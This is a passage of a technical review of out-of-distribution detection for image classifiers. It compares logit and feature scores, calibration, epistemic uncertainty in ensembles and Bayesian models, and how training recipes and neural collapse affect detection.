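The full score was best on NINCO, but using the features alone came close. On Hiera-H, the features alone scored 0.809, compared with 0.784 for PostMax, the previous best method, so most of the improvement came from comparing the features with a class average. This supports the claim that logits leave out useful information much more strongly than the claim that a detector also needs the products. The three reduced versions also chose the class by similarity instead of by logit, so part of their shortfall may come from misclassifying known images.

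### Recovering the signal without OOD data

Several other post-hoc detectors try to correct the weighting using ID data alone, each with its own assumption about where OOD inputs will differ.

ReAct assumes that OOD inputs cause a few abnormally large activations, which can raise a logit. It replaces each activation $h_i$ with $\min(h_i, c)$, where the limit $c$ is chosen from ID data, and computes the energy from the new logits. This assumption is compatible with the familiarity hypothesis, since an image could activate fewer features overall and still activate one or two very strongly.

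The length of the feature vector is a less dependable sign that an image is unknown. PostMax divides the largest logit by this length, which helps if unknown images have longer vectors, but Dietterich and Guyer found that they have shorter ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that the pattern varies between networks and even between classes, so dividing by the length can make detection worse.

Virtual-logit Matching (ViM), which Haoqi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a hybrid detector that combines features with logits. It finds the main directions in which ID features vary and measures the length $\lVert r(x) \rVert$ of whatever part of a new feature vector lies outside them. It scales this length by a constant $\alpha$ to match the size of a typical logit, and treats the result as the logit of an extra class. Ranking inputs by the probability of this extra class is equivalent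 to using the score

$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)} - \alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert$$

which is the energy score minus a penalty for unusual features. The penalty can catch changes that leave every logit the same.

Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Jie Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, removes some directions instead. It subtracts a background distance $d_0(x)$, computed with the mean and covariance of all training features regardless of class, from the usual squared distance $d_c(x)$ to each class:

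$$s_{\text{rel}}(x) = -\min_c \left( d_c(x) - d_0(x) \right)$$

In directions unrelated to the classes, the two distances are equal and cancel, leaving only the distance in directions that separate the classes.

In a well-trained classifier, the directions that separate the classes usually account for most of the variance. ViM adds weight to the remaining directions, while Relative Mahalanobis distance removes weight from them. ViM should therefore do better on OOD inputs that change something the classifier normally ignores, and Relative Mahalanobis distance should do better on inputs that fall between the known classes.

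Li and colleagues tested both methods on ImageNet-OOD. The methods helped on the ResNets, but on the transformers they did only slightly better than ordinary Mahalanobis distance, or worse. Mahalanobis distance with components chosen using the OOD data did best on every network.

Li and colleagues also tested a hybrid score, the sum of the normalised Mahalanobis distance and MSP scores. If the two usually failed on different inputs, the sum should beat both. It did for some networks on Textures, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Combining scores can help detect far OOD data that one score misses, but it can't detect a difference that neither score measures.

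### Why rankings vary between datasets

By 2021, researchers had reported the best results to date for several detectors, each on its own selection of datasets. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared these detectors under the same conditions, using a ResNet-34 and 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than MSP on 14 pairs and a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12. ODIN adjusts the softmax temperature and slightly alters each input before scoring it. No detector beat another on all 16 pairs.

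The amount of training data also changed the ranking of the methods. With 10% of the ID training data, Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on only three pairs. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix from few examples, a statistical problem in addition to that of choosing the right directions.

They built two artificial datasets to show that these reversals can occur even when the classifier is perfect. Each has two features and two known classes, which a linear classifier separates with 100% accuracy. In the first dataset, the OOD inputs lie far from all ID inputs and from the decision boundary. MSP gives them higher confidence than the ID inputs, so its AUROC is 0, while the distance to the nearest training example has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the OOD inputs lie close to the boundary, near a few ID outliers. MSP has an AUROC of 1, but the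 AUROC of distance drops to 0.325 because the OOD inputs are so close to the outliers.

Real datasets are rarely so extreme, but a similar contrast may explain why Mahalanobis distance did well in Tajwar and colleagues' tests and badly in Dietterich and Guyer's. Tajwar and colleagues took their OOD images from other datasets, such as house numbers for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Such images can change the features in ways unrelated to the known classes, and Mahalanobis distance counts those changes. Dietterich and Guyer held out classes from the same dataset, so known and unknown images looked broadly similar and differed mainly in the object. The two studies also used different networks and training methods, which can change a detector's ranking.

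## Why doubt about the label is not evidence of novelty

Scores computed from the logits can fail to separate ID from OOD inputs even when the features do. They reflect how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose, and it can be unsure about an ordinary input and confident about a completely unfamiliar one.

Softmax probabilities are conditional on the input belonging to a known class. For the cat-and-dog classifier, the full probability that a picture shows a dog is a product of two factors:

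$$p(\text{dog} \mid x) = p(\text{dog} \mid x, \text{known class}) \times p(\text{known class} \mid x)$$

The classifier estimates only the first factor. It might give an airplane a probability of 0.95 for "dog" while anyone looking at the picture would put the second factor near zero, and the two numbers would not conflict. MSP uses the first factor as a stand-in for the second. This often works, perhaps because unknown objects lack the features of known classes, as Dietterich and Guyer argue. But the link between the two factors is a tendency of trained networks and doesn't follow from the meaning of the probabilities.

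The first factor, $p(y \mid x)$, has no correct value for inputs that the training distribution can't produce. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that it equals $p(x,y)/p(x)$, and that the numerator and denominator are both zero for such inputs. A network still outputs a number. Mukhoti and colleagues trained five networks on the same one-dimensional data and compared the entropy of their softmax probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. All five had high entropy where the classes overlapped in the training data. In a region without training data, some had low entropy and others had high entropy.

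Mukhoti and colleagues found a similar result with images. They trained a network on MNIST mixed with digits that had several plausible readings. The network's softmax entropy separated the ambiguous digits from the clear ones, but its values for pictures of clothing were arbitrary and overlapped with those for the digits.

### Calibration and unseen classes

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Among all inputs whose top class receives probability $c$, a share $c$ should be correct:

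$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

This is a statement about averages over a distribution of inputs, so it can hold for one distribution and fail for another. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) notes that the usual training losses are averages over in-distribution data, so nothing controls the uncertainty on other inputs unless the training set includes out-of-distribution examples.

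Suppose a classifier calibrated on in-distribution data makes 1,000 predictions with 90% confidence after deployment, and 200 of the inputs come from unseen classes. Those 200 predictions are all wrong. About 720 of the other 800 are correct if the classifier is still calibrated on them, and fewer if the known classes have changed in appearance. Accuracy at 90% confidence is then at most about 72%.

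Reporting 72% instead of 90% would restore calibration for this mixture, but it would require knowing that a fifth of these inputs are new. It also wouldn't help identify the new inputs, because all 1,000 would still have the same score. Any correction that preserves the order of the confidences leaves the AUROC of MSP unchanged.

A network can therefore be well calibrated on ID data and still be mediocre at detection. In 25 runs by Mukhoti and colleagues, the confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10 differed from their accuracy by an average of only 0.85 percentage points on CIFAR-10 test images. Their softmax entropy separated those images from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.894, which means that in about one in ten pairs with one image from each dataset, the CIFAR-10 image had the higher entropy.

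### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that ReLU networks become more confident as inputs move further from the training data in almost any direction.

The proof relies on the shape of the function that such a network computes. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. The inputs that switch on the same set of units form a linear region, inside which every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A network has finitely many of these regions, and all of them are convex. If we multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, it therefore eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logits are

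$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the weights and constant for class $k$ in that region. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls away from the others at a constant rate. If its lead over the only other class is $0.5\alpha - 1$, its probability is 0.5 at $\alpha = 2$, 0.95 at $\alpha = 8$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 20$. Raising the softmax temperature only means that $\alpha$ must be larger to reach the same confidence.

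The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights in a region, which is a mild condition, and that inputs can grow without limit, which pixel values can't. Hein and colleagues therefore tested how far the effect carries over to images. They scaled up images of random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor was 8.1. They then reduced every pixel value above the valid maximum to that maximum, which at a factor of 8.1 affects nearly nine in ten values. For each of four training datasets, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence.

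Unscaled noise was less of a problem. The CIFAR-10 network gave it an average confidence of 0.825, compared with 0.949 for real test images, and the AUROC was 0.827. When Hein and colleagues adjusted each pixel of the noise slightly to maximise confidence, the AUROC fell to 0.035. So the network was usually less confident on noise than on real images, but small changes to the noise reversed this.

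Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave differently. Their units respond to the distance from particular training points, and Hein and colleagues also prove that, far from the data, the networks' class probabilities approach an even split.

This mechanism probably doesn't explain most confident errors on ordinary photographs. The logits are linear in the features, so one logit's lead can grow without limit only if the features do too, and Mahalanobis distance would eventually flag such features. Dietterich and Guyer found that images of unknown classes tend to have shorter feature vectors than images of known classes. When a model confidently labels a photograph of a dog "cat", the more likely reason is that the dog shares features with cats.

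### Ambiguous known images and confident unknown ones

Li and colleagues looked for both ways in which label uncertainty can mislead a detector. They first looked at known images that seem uncertain, using ImageNet pictures that show several of its classes at once, such as a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor. ImageNet gives each picture one official label, but human annotators had recorded all the labels that apply. A classifier should divide its probability among these labels, and the networks were much less certain on these pictures than on the rest of the ID data. The scores separated these pictures from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

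This figure is for a deliberately chosen subset. AUROC averages over ID inputs, so if a fifth of the ID images had an AUROC of 0.6 and the rest 0.8, the overall AUROC would be 0.76. The average doesn't show that a detector's false alarms would fall mostly on crowded scenes, which may be most of what a robot or a car sees.

In the simplest case of a model confidently classifying unknown images, Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks in CIFAR-10. The network classified dogs as trucks, and its confidence on the dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks. Li and colleagues conclude that no method based on uncertainty could separate the two. This is true of MSP and entropy, which rank inputs identically when there are only two classes, but not necessarily of the energy score, which can differ between inputs with the same probabilities.

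Larger networks made similar mistakes. All the logit scores that Li and colleagues tried on ImageNet classifiers performed about as well as chance on the photographs of striped surfaces in Textures. Some of the classifiers' confident predictions may be correct, since Textures overlaps with ImageNet's classes and a close-up of stripes could show a zebra. But this seems unlikely to explain the whole result.

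Li and colleagues also tested 14 pretrained networks on three OOD datasets. MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the averages for max logit, entropy and energy were also above 60%. The results varied considerably with the dataset and score. On Textures alone, the average was about 60% for MSP and 49% for max logit.

Their language experiment used BART, a language model fine-tuned on Multi-NLI. This dataset consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right on 96.3% of ID test pairs. Li and colleagues tested whether its uncertainty could flag pairs from two other datasets:

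| OOD dataset | MSP | Max logit | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (pairs based on image captions) | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.950 |
| QNLI (questions paired with sentences from Wikipedia) | 0.826 | 0.884 | 0.827 | 0.883 |

These are FPR95 values, so a score unrelated to novelty would get 0.95. The SNLI results are no better than that, and the QNLI results are only slightly better. The paper's main text gives 0.92 for QNLI, which is higher than any of its detailed QNLI results.

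The SNLI result is less damaging than it looks because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI. The shift is in the style of the sentences, so the correct answer is always one of the labels the model can give. High confidence is appropriate wherever the model is right. If the aim is to catch errors, as Guérin and colleagues recommend, a monitor should accept the pairs that the model labels correctly. QNLI is a different task with different labels, so confident answers there are harder to defend.

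### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Many researchers accept that softmax confidence mixes different kinds of uncertainty, and they propose to separate them. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. For example, a blurred photograph might show a cat or a dog, and more training data would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and more data can reduce it. An unfamiliar input seems an obvious case of epistemic uncertainty.

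To measure epistemic uncertainty, one needs a range of models that all fit the training data. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over its weights $\theta$ and updates it on the training data to obtain a posterior. A deep ensemble is a cheaper alternative, consisting of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. In both cases, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly in two:

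$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta \mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual models. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the label and the weights, and it measures how much the models disagree. Two networks are enough to show the difference:

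| Input | Probability of "dog" from each network | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred pet | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Airplane, networks disagree | 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Airplane, networks agree | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

Unlike total entropy, mutual information can distinguish the blurred pet from the first airplane. But it fails on the second airplane because it still measures disagreement about the label. This is Li and colleagues' main objection to using epistemic uncertainty as a detection score.

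### Does epistemic uncertainty disappear as data accumulate?

Li and colleagues also argue that with unlimited ID data, the posterior would shrink to a single setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty would vanish everywhere. OOD inputs would still exist, so epistemic uncertainty can't be the right quantity for detecting them. A detector based on it should also get worse as ID data accumulate.

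They illustrate this with the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They kept these features fixed and trained a linear layer on them to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. They then used a Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian distribution around the layer's trained weights, narrower in directions where the training data constrain them more. As the training set grew, this distribution narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary network with a single setting of the weights.

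D'Angelo and Henning give an even simpler example, in which only two hypotheses are possible and they make different predictions on every input. With enough ID data, the learner can tell which one is right. Its epistemic uncertainty then vanishes on both ID and OOD inputs, even though it has never seen an OOD input.

Both examples assume that the ID data settle what the model does elsewhere. A formula from Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, shows how much depends on this. For two classes and a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $V$, the averaged prediction is approximately

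$$p(\text{dog} \mid x) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu \cdot h(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, h(x)^{\top} V \, h(x)}}\right)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The denominator grows with the uncertainty about the logit and pulls the prediction towards 0.5. It also solves the problem of growing confidence far from the data. If the features become very large, the numerator and the denominator grow at the same rate, and the confidence can't exceed

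$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. With $\lVert\mu\rVert = 2$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 4$, this limit is 0.83. If more data reduce $\lambda_{\min}$ to 0.4, the limit rises to 0.994 and offers little protection, much as Li and colleagues would predict.

But the limit uses the direction in which the data constrain the weights most tightly. In the earlier two-feature classifier, the data don't constrain the weight $w_2$ at all, because $x_2$ is zero in every training image. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the posterior for such a weight is identical to its prior for any number of training images, provided the prior treats the weight as independent of the others.

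Suppose the data have fixed $w_1$ at 3, and $w_2$ still has its prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. A dog at $(1,0)$ has a logit of 3 whatever $w_2$ is, so every model gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 and epistemic uncertainty is zero. For an airplane at $(1,4)$, the logit is $3 + 4w_2$. The averaged probability of "dog" is about 0.75 and the epistemic uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, and training on more cats and dogs would not change either number.

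Now let $x_2$ vary slightly among the training images for reasons unrelated to the label. Each image then narrows the posterior for $w_2$ a little. As the posterior variance drops from 1 to 0.1 and then 0.01, the airplane's probability of being a dog rises from 0.75 to 0.91 and then 0.95, and the detector loses its signal. Li and colleagues observed this decline. Their features came from a network trained on a thousand classes and probably varied in most directions even within three of them, which left few weights unconstrained. The experiment also held the features fixed, so it excluded uncertainty about them.

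Epistemic uncertainty therefore disappears on ID inputs under suitable conditions, but not in general on OOD inputs. In *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) prove that mutual information goes to zero if the model can represent the true process and its parameters converge to the correct values. They add, without proof, that mutual information can remain large on an OOD input, where the data may not constrain the model.

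### How much the unconstrained weights help

The surviving uncertainty is useful only if OOD inputs activate the unconstrained weights and the training method preserves their variety. Neither is certain.

Izmailov and colleagues found that random noise tends to break the regularities of the training images, while rotating or shearing an image tends to preserve them. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal has the same kinds of edges and colours as the training photographs, so it should probably behave more like a rotated image than like noise. If so, these weights should help more with corrupted or artificial inputs than with new classes. This is a conjecture, because they measured accuracy rather than detection.

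Deep ensembles may not preserve the variety. If weight decay has shrunk $w_2$ to zero in every member, each member assigns the airplane a 0.95 probability of being a dog. Without weight decay, $w_2$ keeps a different random value in each member, so the members' predictions for the airplane would differ. Practitioners usually choose the weight decay setting for accuracy, but it can also determine whether an ensemble has any epistemic uncertainty about such an input.

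Unconstrained weights are a special case of a broader dependence on the prior. D'Angelo and Henning compare neural networks with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model defined directly by how strongly its outputs at two inputs $x$ and $x'$ are correlated. The common RBF kernel sets this correlation to

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\ell$ sets how quickly it fades with distance. An input far from all the training data has almost no correlation with any of them, so its uncertainty stays at the prior level. More ID data don't change this unless they land nearby.

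Very wide neural networks are equivalent to Gaussian processes, with a kernel that depends on the architecture. D'Angelo and Henning computed the exact posterior for infinitely wide versions of several common architectures on two clusters of points. The resulting uncertainty didn't follow the distribution of the data, and poor approximation can't be the cause because the posterior was exact. Networks of ordinary width behaved similarly. They also argue that good generalisation trades off against high uncertainty on OOD inputs, because a prior that lets a model extend what it has learned to new regions also makes it more certain there.

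### Ensembles on benchmarks

In practice, ensembles improve detection. Mukhoti and colleagues compared single networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ensembles of five networks. The table gives AUROC for three OOD datasets, averaged over 25 runs.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, single network | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.944 |
| Total entropy, ensemble | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.977 |
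| Mutual information, ensemble | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.972 |

The ensemble beat the single network on all three datasets, but isolating epistemic uncertainty with mutual information helped on only one. If epistemic uncertainty were the signal and aleatoric uncertainty only noise, mutual information should have performed best on all three. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, so there is little aleatoric uncertainty to remove. Part of the ensemble's lead may also come from its slightly higher classification accuracy, 96.6% against 96.0%.

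Other comparisons favour mutual information. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (January 2026) found it more informative than MSP for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, while MSP was better at finding misclassified ID images. This pattern would be expected if errors come from both kinds of uncertainty, but the result comes from a single run. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) also found that mutual information separated OOD inputs more reliably than two other measures of epistemic uncertainty, but warned that the ranking can depend on the kind of shift.

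The two uncertainties are also harder to separate in practice than in the equation. Guilhoto and colleagues cite a benchmark in which several methods' estimates of the two often had rank correlations above 0.94, so both scores put inputs in nearly the same order. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also describes "epistemic collapse", a drop in epistemic uncertainty that researchers commonly observe as networks get larger. Larger networks could therefore make an ensemble's members agree more, even with the same amount of data.

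Despite these problems, OOD detection has become a standard test of epistemic uncertainty. *probly* (2026), which introduces a software library for uncertainty methods, justifies the test by calling an input from an unseen distribution the prototypical case of ignorance. In its comparison on ImageNet, evidential models, which are single networks trained to output a measure of their own uncertainty along with the prediction, were among the worst detectors. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) presents its OOD results more cautiously, as a comparison on particular shifts and not as evidence that mutual information is a reliable detector in general.

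### Tying uncertainty to the training data

In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) respond directly to Li and colleagues' objection that the uncertainty of Bayesian and ensemble methods concerns labels. They acknowledge the objection and don't claim to resolve it, but their method makes label uncertainty depend explicitly on how close an input is to the training data.

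The method outputs a credal set, which is a set of class distributions that the evidence leaves plausible. It works in three steps:

1. Compare the input's features with those of every training example. Each example receives a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks with distance.
2. Add up the weights to get the total evidence $e(x)$, and use each class's share of it as the best estimate $\hat{p}$.
3. Keep every distribution $p$ that satisfies

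$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{p} \,\|\, p) \le \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{e(x)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how plausible a distribution must be. The detection score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set.

Suppose an input's neighbours in feature space are all cats and $\alpha = 0.95$. If the total evidence is 100, the set includes only distributions that give "cat" a probability of at least 0.9995. If the evidence is 0.01, "cat" can have any probability from 0.006 to 1. An ensemble might be equally confident in both cases.

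With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this method had an AUROC of 0.931 against CIFAR-100 and 0.980 against SVHN. The best of the other credal methods that Löhr and colleagues tested, most of them based on ensembles, reached 0.918 and 0.972.

The improvement both answers and supports Li and colleagues' diagnosis. Apart from a constant factor, $e(x)$ estimates the density of ID features around the input, so the method does better by measuring something other than disagreement about labels. It can therefore fail in the same ways as feature-based scores. If a dog's features lie among those of cats, the evidence is high and the set stays small.

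More training data can also affect a detector based on credal sets. If the weighting function is fixed, evidence grows in proportion to the number of training examples, even at inputs far from all of them, because each example still has a small, nonzero weight there. The credal sets therefore shrink everywhere. But the ratio of evidence between a familiar and an unfamiliar input stays about the same, so the detector can still use the ranking if it adjusts its threshold.

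## How accuracy and class clustering affect detection

In 2022, Sagar Vaze and colleagues found a significant correlation between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its ability to recognise unknown ones. Their paper's title asks whether a good classifier of known classes is all that open-set recognition needs. If the correlation held in general, every advance in classification would also improve detection.

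Part of the correlation is simple arithmetic. MSP tends to give low scores to known images that the classifier gets wrong, and these are easy to confuse with OOD inputs. If a classifier is right on a share $a$ of ID inputs, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = a \cdot \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a) \cdot \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two terms compare OOD inputs with the correctly and incorrectly classified ID inputs. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured both for MSP on a large set of networks and found 0.907 and 0.677. If those two numbers stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 76% to 81% would add only 0.012 to AUROC. A new training method could easily change the two numbers themselves by more than that.

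The effect also depends on the score. GRAM, a detector that compares correlations among activations in many layers with those seen in training, had an AUROC of 0.897 on both groups, so reducing the classifier's mistakes would not improve its AUROC. Better classifiers might still have better features, for instance because they respond to more specific parts of known objects, but that would need to be tested.

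### One network trained in 56 ways

Earlier studies usually compared networks of different designs and sizes, so accuracy was not the only thing that varied. Krumpl and colleagues kept the design and data fixed by collecting 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet and none tuned for OOD detection. Fifteen had adversarial training of increasing strength, which teaches a network to resist images altered to fool it. Another 22 used data augmentation, seven learned their features with contrastive or self-supervised methods, and ten used modern training recipes that combine several techniques. The last two were the original network and one with random, frozen filters. The team ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each network, with eight OOD datasets ranging from unseen classes similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

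Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original network's 76.19% and then fell. The Spearman correlation between the two, which compares their rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.38 up to that accuracy, −0.082 above it, and 0.04 over all 56 networks.

Adversarial training accounts for most of the rise. As the attacks used in training got stronger, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 54.6% and average AUROC from 0.889 to 0.706. Low accuracy doesn't always lower AUROC. A network trained only on stylised versions of ImageNet pictures was just 60.2% accurate, but its average AUROC of 0.847 matched that of a network trained with a modern recipe, which was 80.1% accurate.

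The fall is steeper than −0.082 suggests. That figure seems to pool results from individual detectors and datasets, which vary widely for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* lists each network's average AUROC. Across the 27 networks with accuracy at or above 76.19%, these averages have a Spearman correlation with accuracy of about −0.58.

Even so, accuracy itself probably doesn't harm detection. The augmentation methods AutoAugment and MixUp both gave about 77.5% accuracy, but the average AUROC was 0.895 with AutoAugment and 0.841 with MixUp. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of the same image, beat the original network on both accuracy and detection. The networks that detected worst were instead similar in how their training recipes treated labels and features.

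### What MixUp and similar recipes do to a network

MixUp trains on blends of two images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and splits the label between their classes in proportion to area. TorchVision 2, a training recipe from the PyTorch library, uses both Mixup and CutMix. It also uses stronger augmentation, averages the weights over training, and applies label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes.

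The table compares these recipes with the original network. The last two columns give FPR95 on iNaturalist.

| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC, all detectors | Max logit, FPR95 | ReAct, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 0.891 | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 0.841 | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.797 | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 0.743 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

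One likely cause is that soft labels limit the gap between the largest logit and the others. With an ordinary label, the cross-entropy loss on a picture of a dog keeps falling as the dog logit grows relative to the cat logit. If label smoothing sets the target at 0.95 for dog and 0.05 for cat, the loss is lowest when the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by $\log 19$, or 2.94, and a larger gap increases the loss. For a MixUp image that is 70% dog and 30% cat, the best gap is only 0.85. Familiar images normally stand out because their logits are large, so limiting those logits makes the images harder to distinguish from unfamiliar ones.

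Krumpl and colleagues saw this narrowing in the max logits of all three recipes. MixUp also reduced the features' total variance, their average length and the number of directions in which they effectively varied. CutMix had similar but slightly stronger effects. With TorchVision 2, variance and length fell much further, and the share of activations close to zero rose more than a hundredfold.

Shorter feature vectors are a particular problem for the max logit and energy scores. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found that these two tended to do best across its standard benchmarks. It suggests that this is because both are sensitive to the length of the feature vector, which was greater for ID images in the two datasets it examined. A training recipe that shortens the vectors of ID images would reduce the two scores' advantage.

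ReAct depends on a different pattern. In the original network, the average activation of each feature is nearly constant on ID images, but lower and more variable on OOD images. Clipping the largest activations therefore affects OOD images more. This pattern is weaker with CutMix than with MixUp, and weaker still with TorchVision 2, where ReAct is little better than a random score. Krumpl and colleagues tuned each adjustable detector on validation data that included OOD images, so outdated settings are unlikely to explain the drop.

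Detectors based on distances or feature statistics, including nearest neighbours, Relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM, lost less performance with modern training recipes. On average, GRAM's AUROC was only 1.7 percentage points lower than on the original network. SCALE, which rescales activations, lost a lot of its performance but still had the best average rank of the 21 detectors, 5.2 against 6.5 for GRAM.

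The match between network and detector affected AUROC more than either one alone. The category of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variance in AUROC, the interaction between network and detector for 21%, the network alone for 10%, and the detector alone for 7%. Leaving out near OOD data, which was hard for every detector, raised the interaction's share to about a third.

These results all come from a single network design. A small check with four vision transformers gave similar results, with higher accuracy but no better detection. A detector's results on the original ResNet-50 are a poor guide to its performance on a newer version of the same network, so it makes sense to test a network together with the detector that will run on it.

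### Changing the loss

Another way to shape the features is to replace cross-entropy. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, trained a ResNet-18 with four losses:

- **Cross-entropy** raises the probability of the correct class.
- **Prototype loss** learns a central point $m_k$ for each class and turns the distances to these points into probabilities. A second term, with a small weight, pulls each image's features towards the point for its class.
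- **Triplet loss** compares an image with one of the same class and one of another class. It is zero once the squared distance to the second exceeds the squared distance to the first by a margin of 1.
- **Average-precision loss** concerns order. For each class, it rewards the network for ranking images of that class above all the others.

The cells below give accuracy, then AUROC on near OOD data and on far OOD data, averaged over five runs.

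| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.0%, 0.882, 0.910 | 77.1%, 0.809, 0.805 | 86.7%, 0.835, 0.912 |
| Prototype | 95.1%, 0.879, 0.913 | 78.2%, 0.800, 0.799 | 86.1%, 0.808, 0.897 |
| Triplet | 93.6%, 0.889, 0.923 | 69.0%, 0.770, 0.805 | 68.1%, 0.744, 0.847 |
| Average precision | 94.9%, 0.888, 0.923 | 77.2%, 0.793, 0.777 | 86.7%, 0.825, 0.905 |

Cross-entropy was the most reliable loss overall, though not the best on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was again a poor predictor of detection performance. On CIFAR-100, the triplet network was eight percentage points less accurate than the cross-entropy network but detected far OOD data just as well. Prototype loss had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100 but was slightly worse than cross-entropy at detection, even though it is explicitly designed to make classes compact.

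Genç and colleagues chose a score to suit each loss, using the distance to the nearest training image for the triplet network and MSP or the entropy of the class probabilities for the other three. The table therefore compares combinations of loss and score. The losses might rank differently if all four networks used a nearest-neighbour score, since Krumpl and colleagues found that networks and detectors interact strongly.

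### Neural collapse

Cross-entropy produces compact classes without any extra term if training goes on long enough. In 2020, Vardan Papyan and colleagues described this tendency as neural collapse. It has four properties:

1. **The features of each class gather around its mean.** The variation within a class shrinks towards zero.
2. **The class means spread out evenly.** Measured from their common centre, they have equal lengths and are as far apart in angle as possible. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(K-1)$. Three means form an equilateral triangle, and a hundred are nearly at right angles to each other. This arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame.
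3. **The weights line up with the means.** The last layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class mean.
4. **The classifier picks the nearest mean.** Its decisions match those of a rule that assigns each image to the class with the closest mean.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, studied how the first property relates to detection by comparing the layers of a VGG17, an older type of image classifier, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse were better at detecting OOD images (correlation 0.77) but worse for transfer (correlation −0.60). Transfer here means training a simple new classifier on a layer's features to recognise another dataset's classes.

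A correlation across layers is weak evidence that collapse causes better detection. Later layers are usually more collapsed, but they also differ from earlier ones in many other ways. A stronger test is to change the amount of collapse on purpose.

### Separate features for detection and transfer

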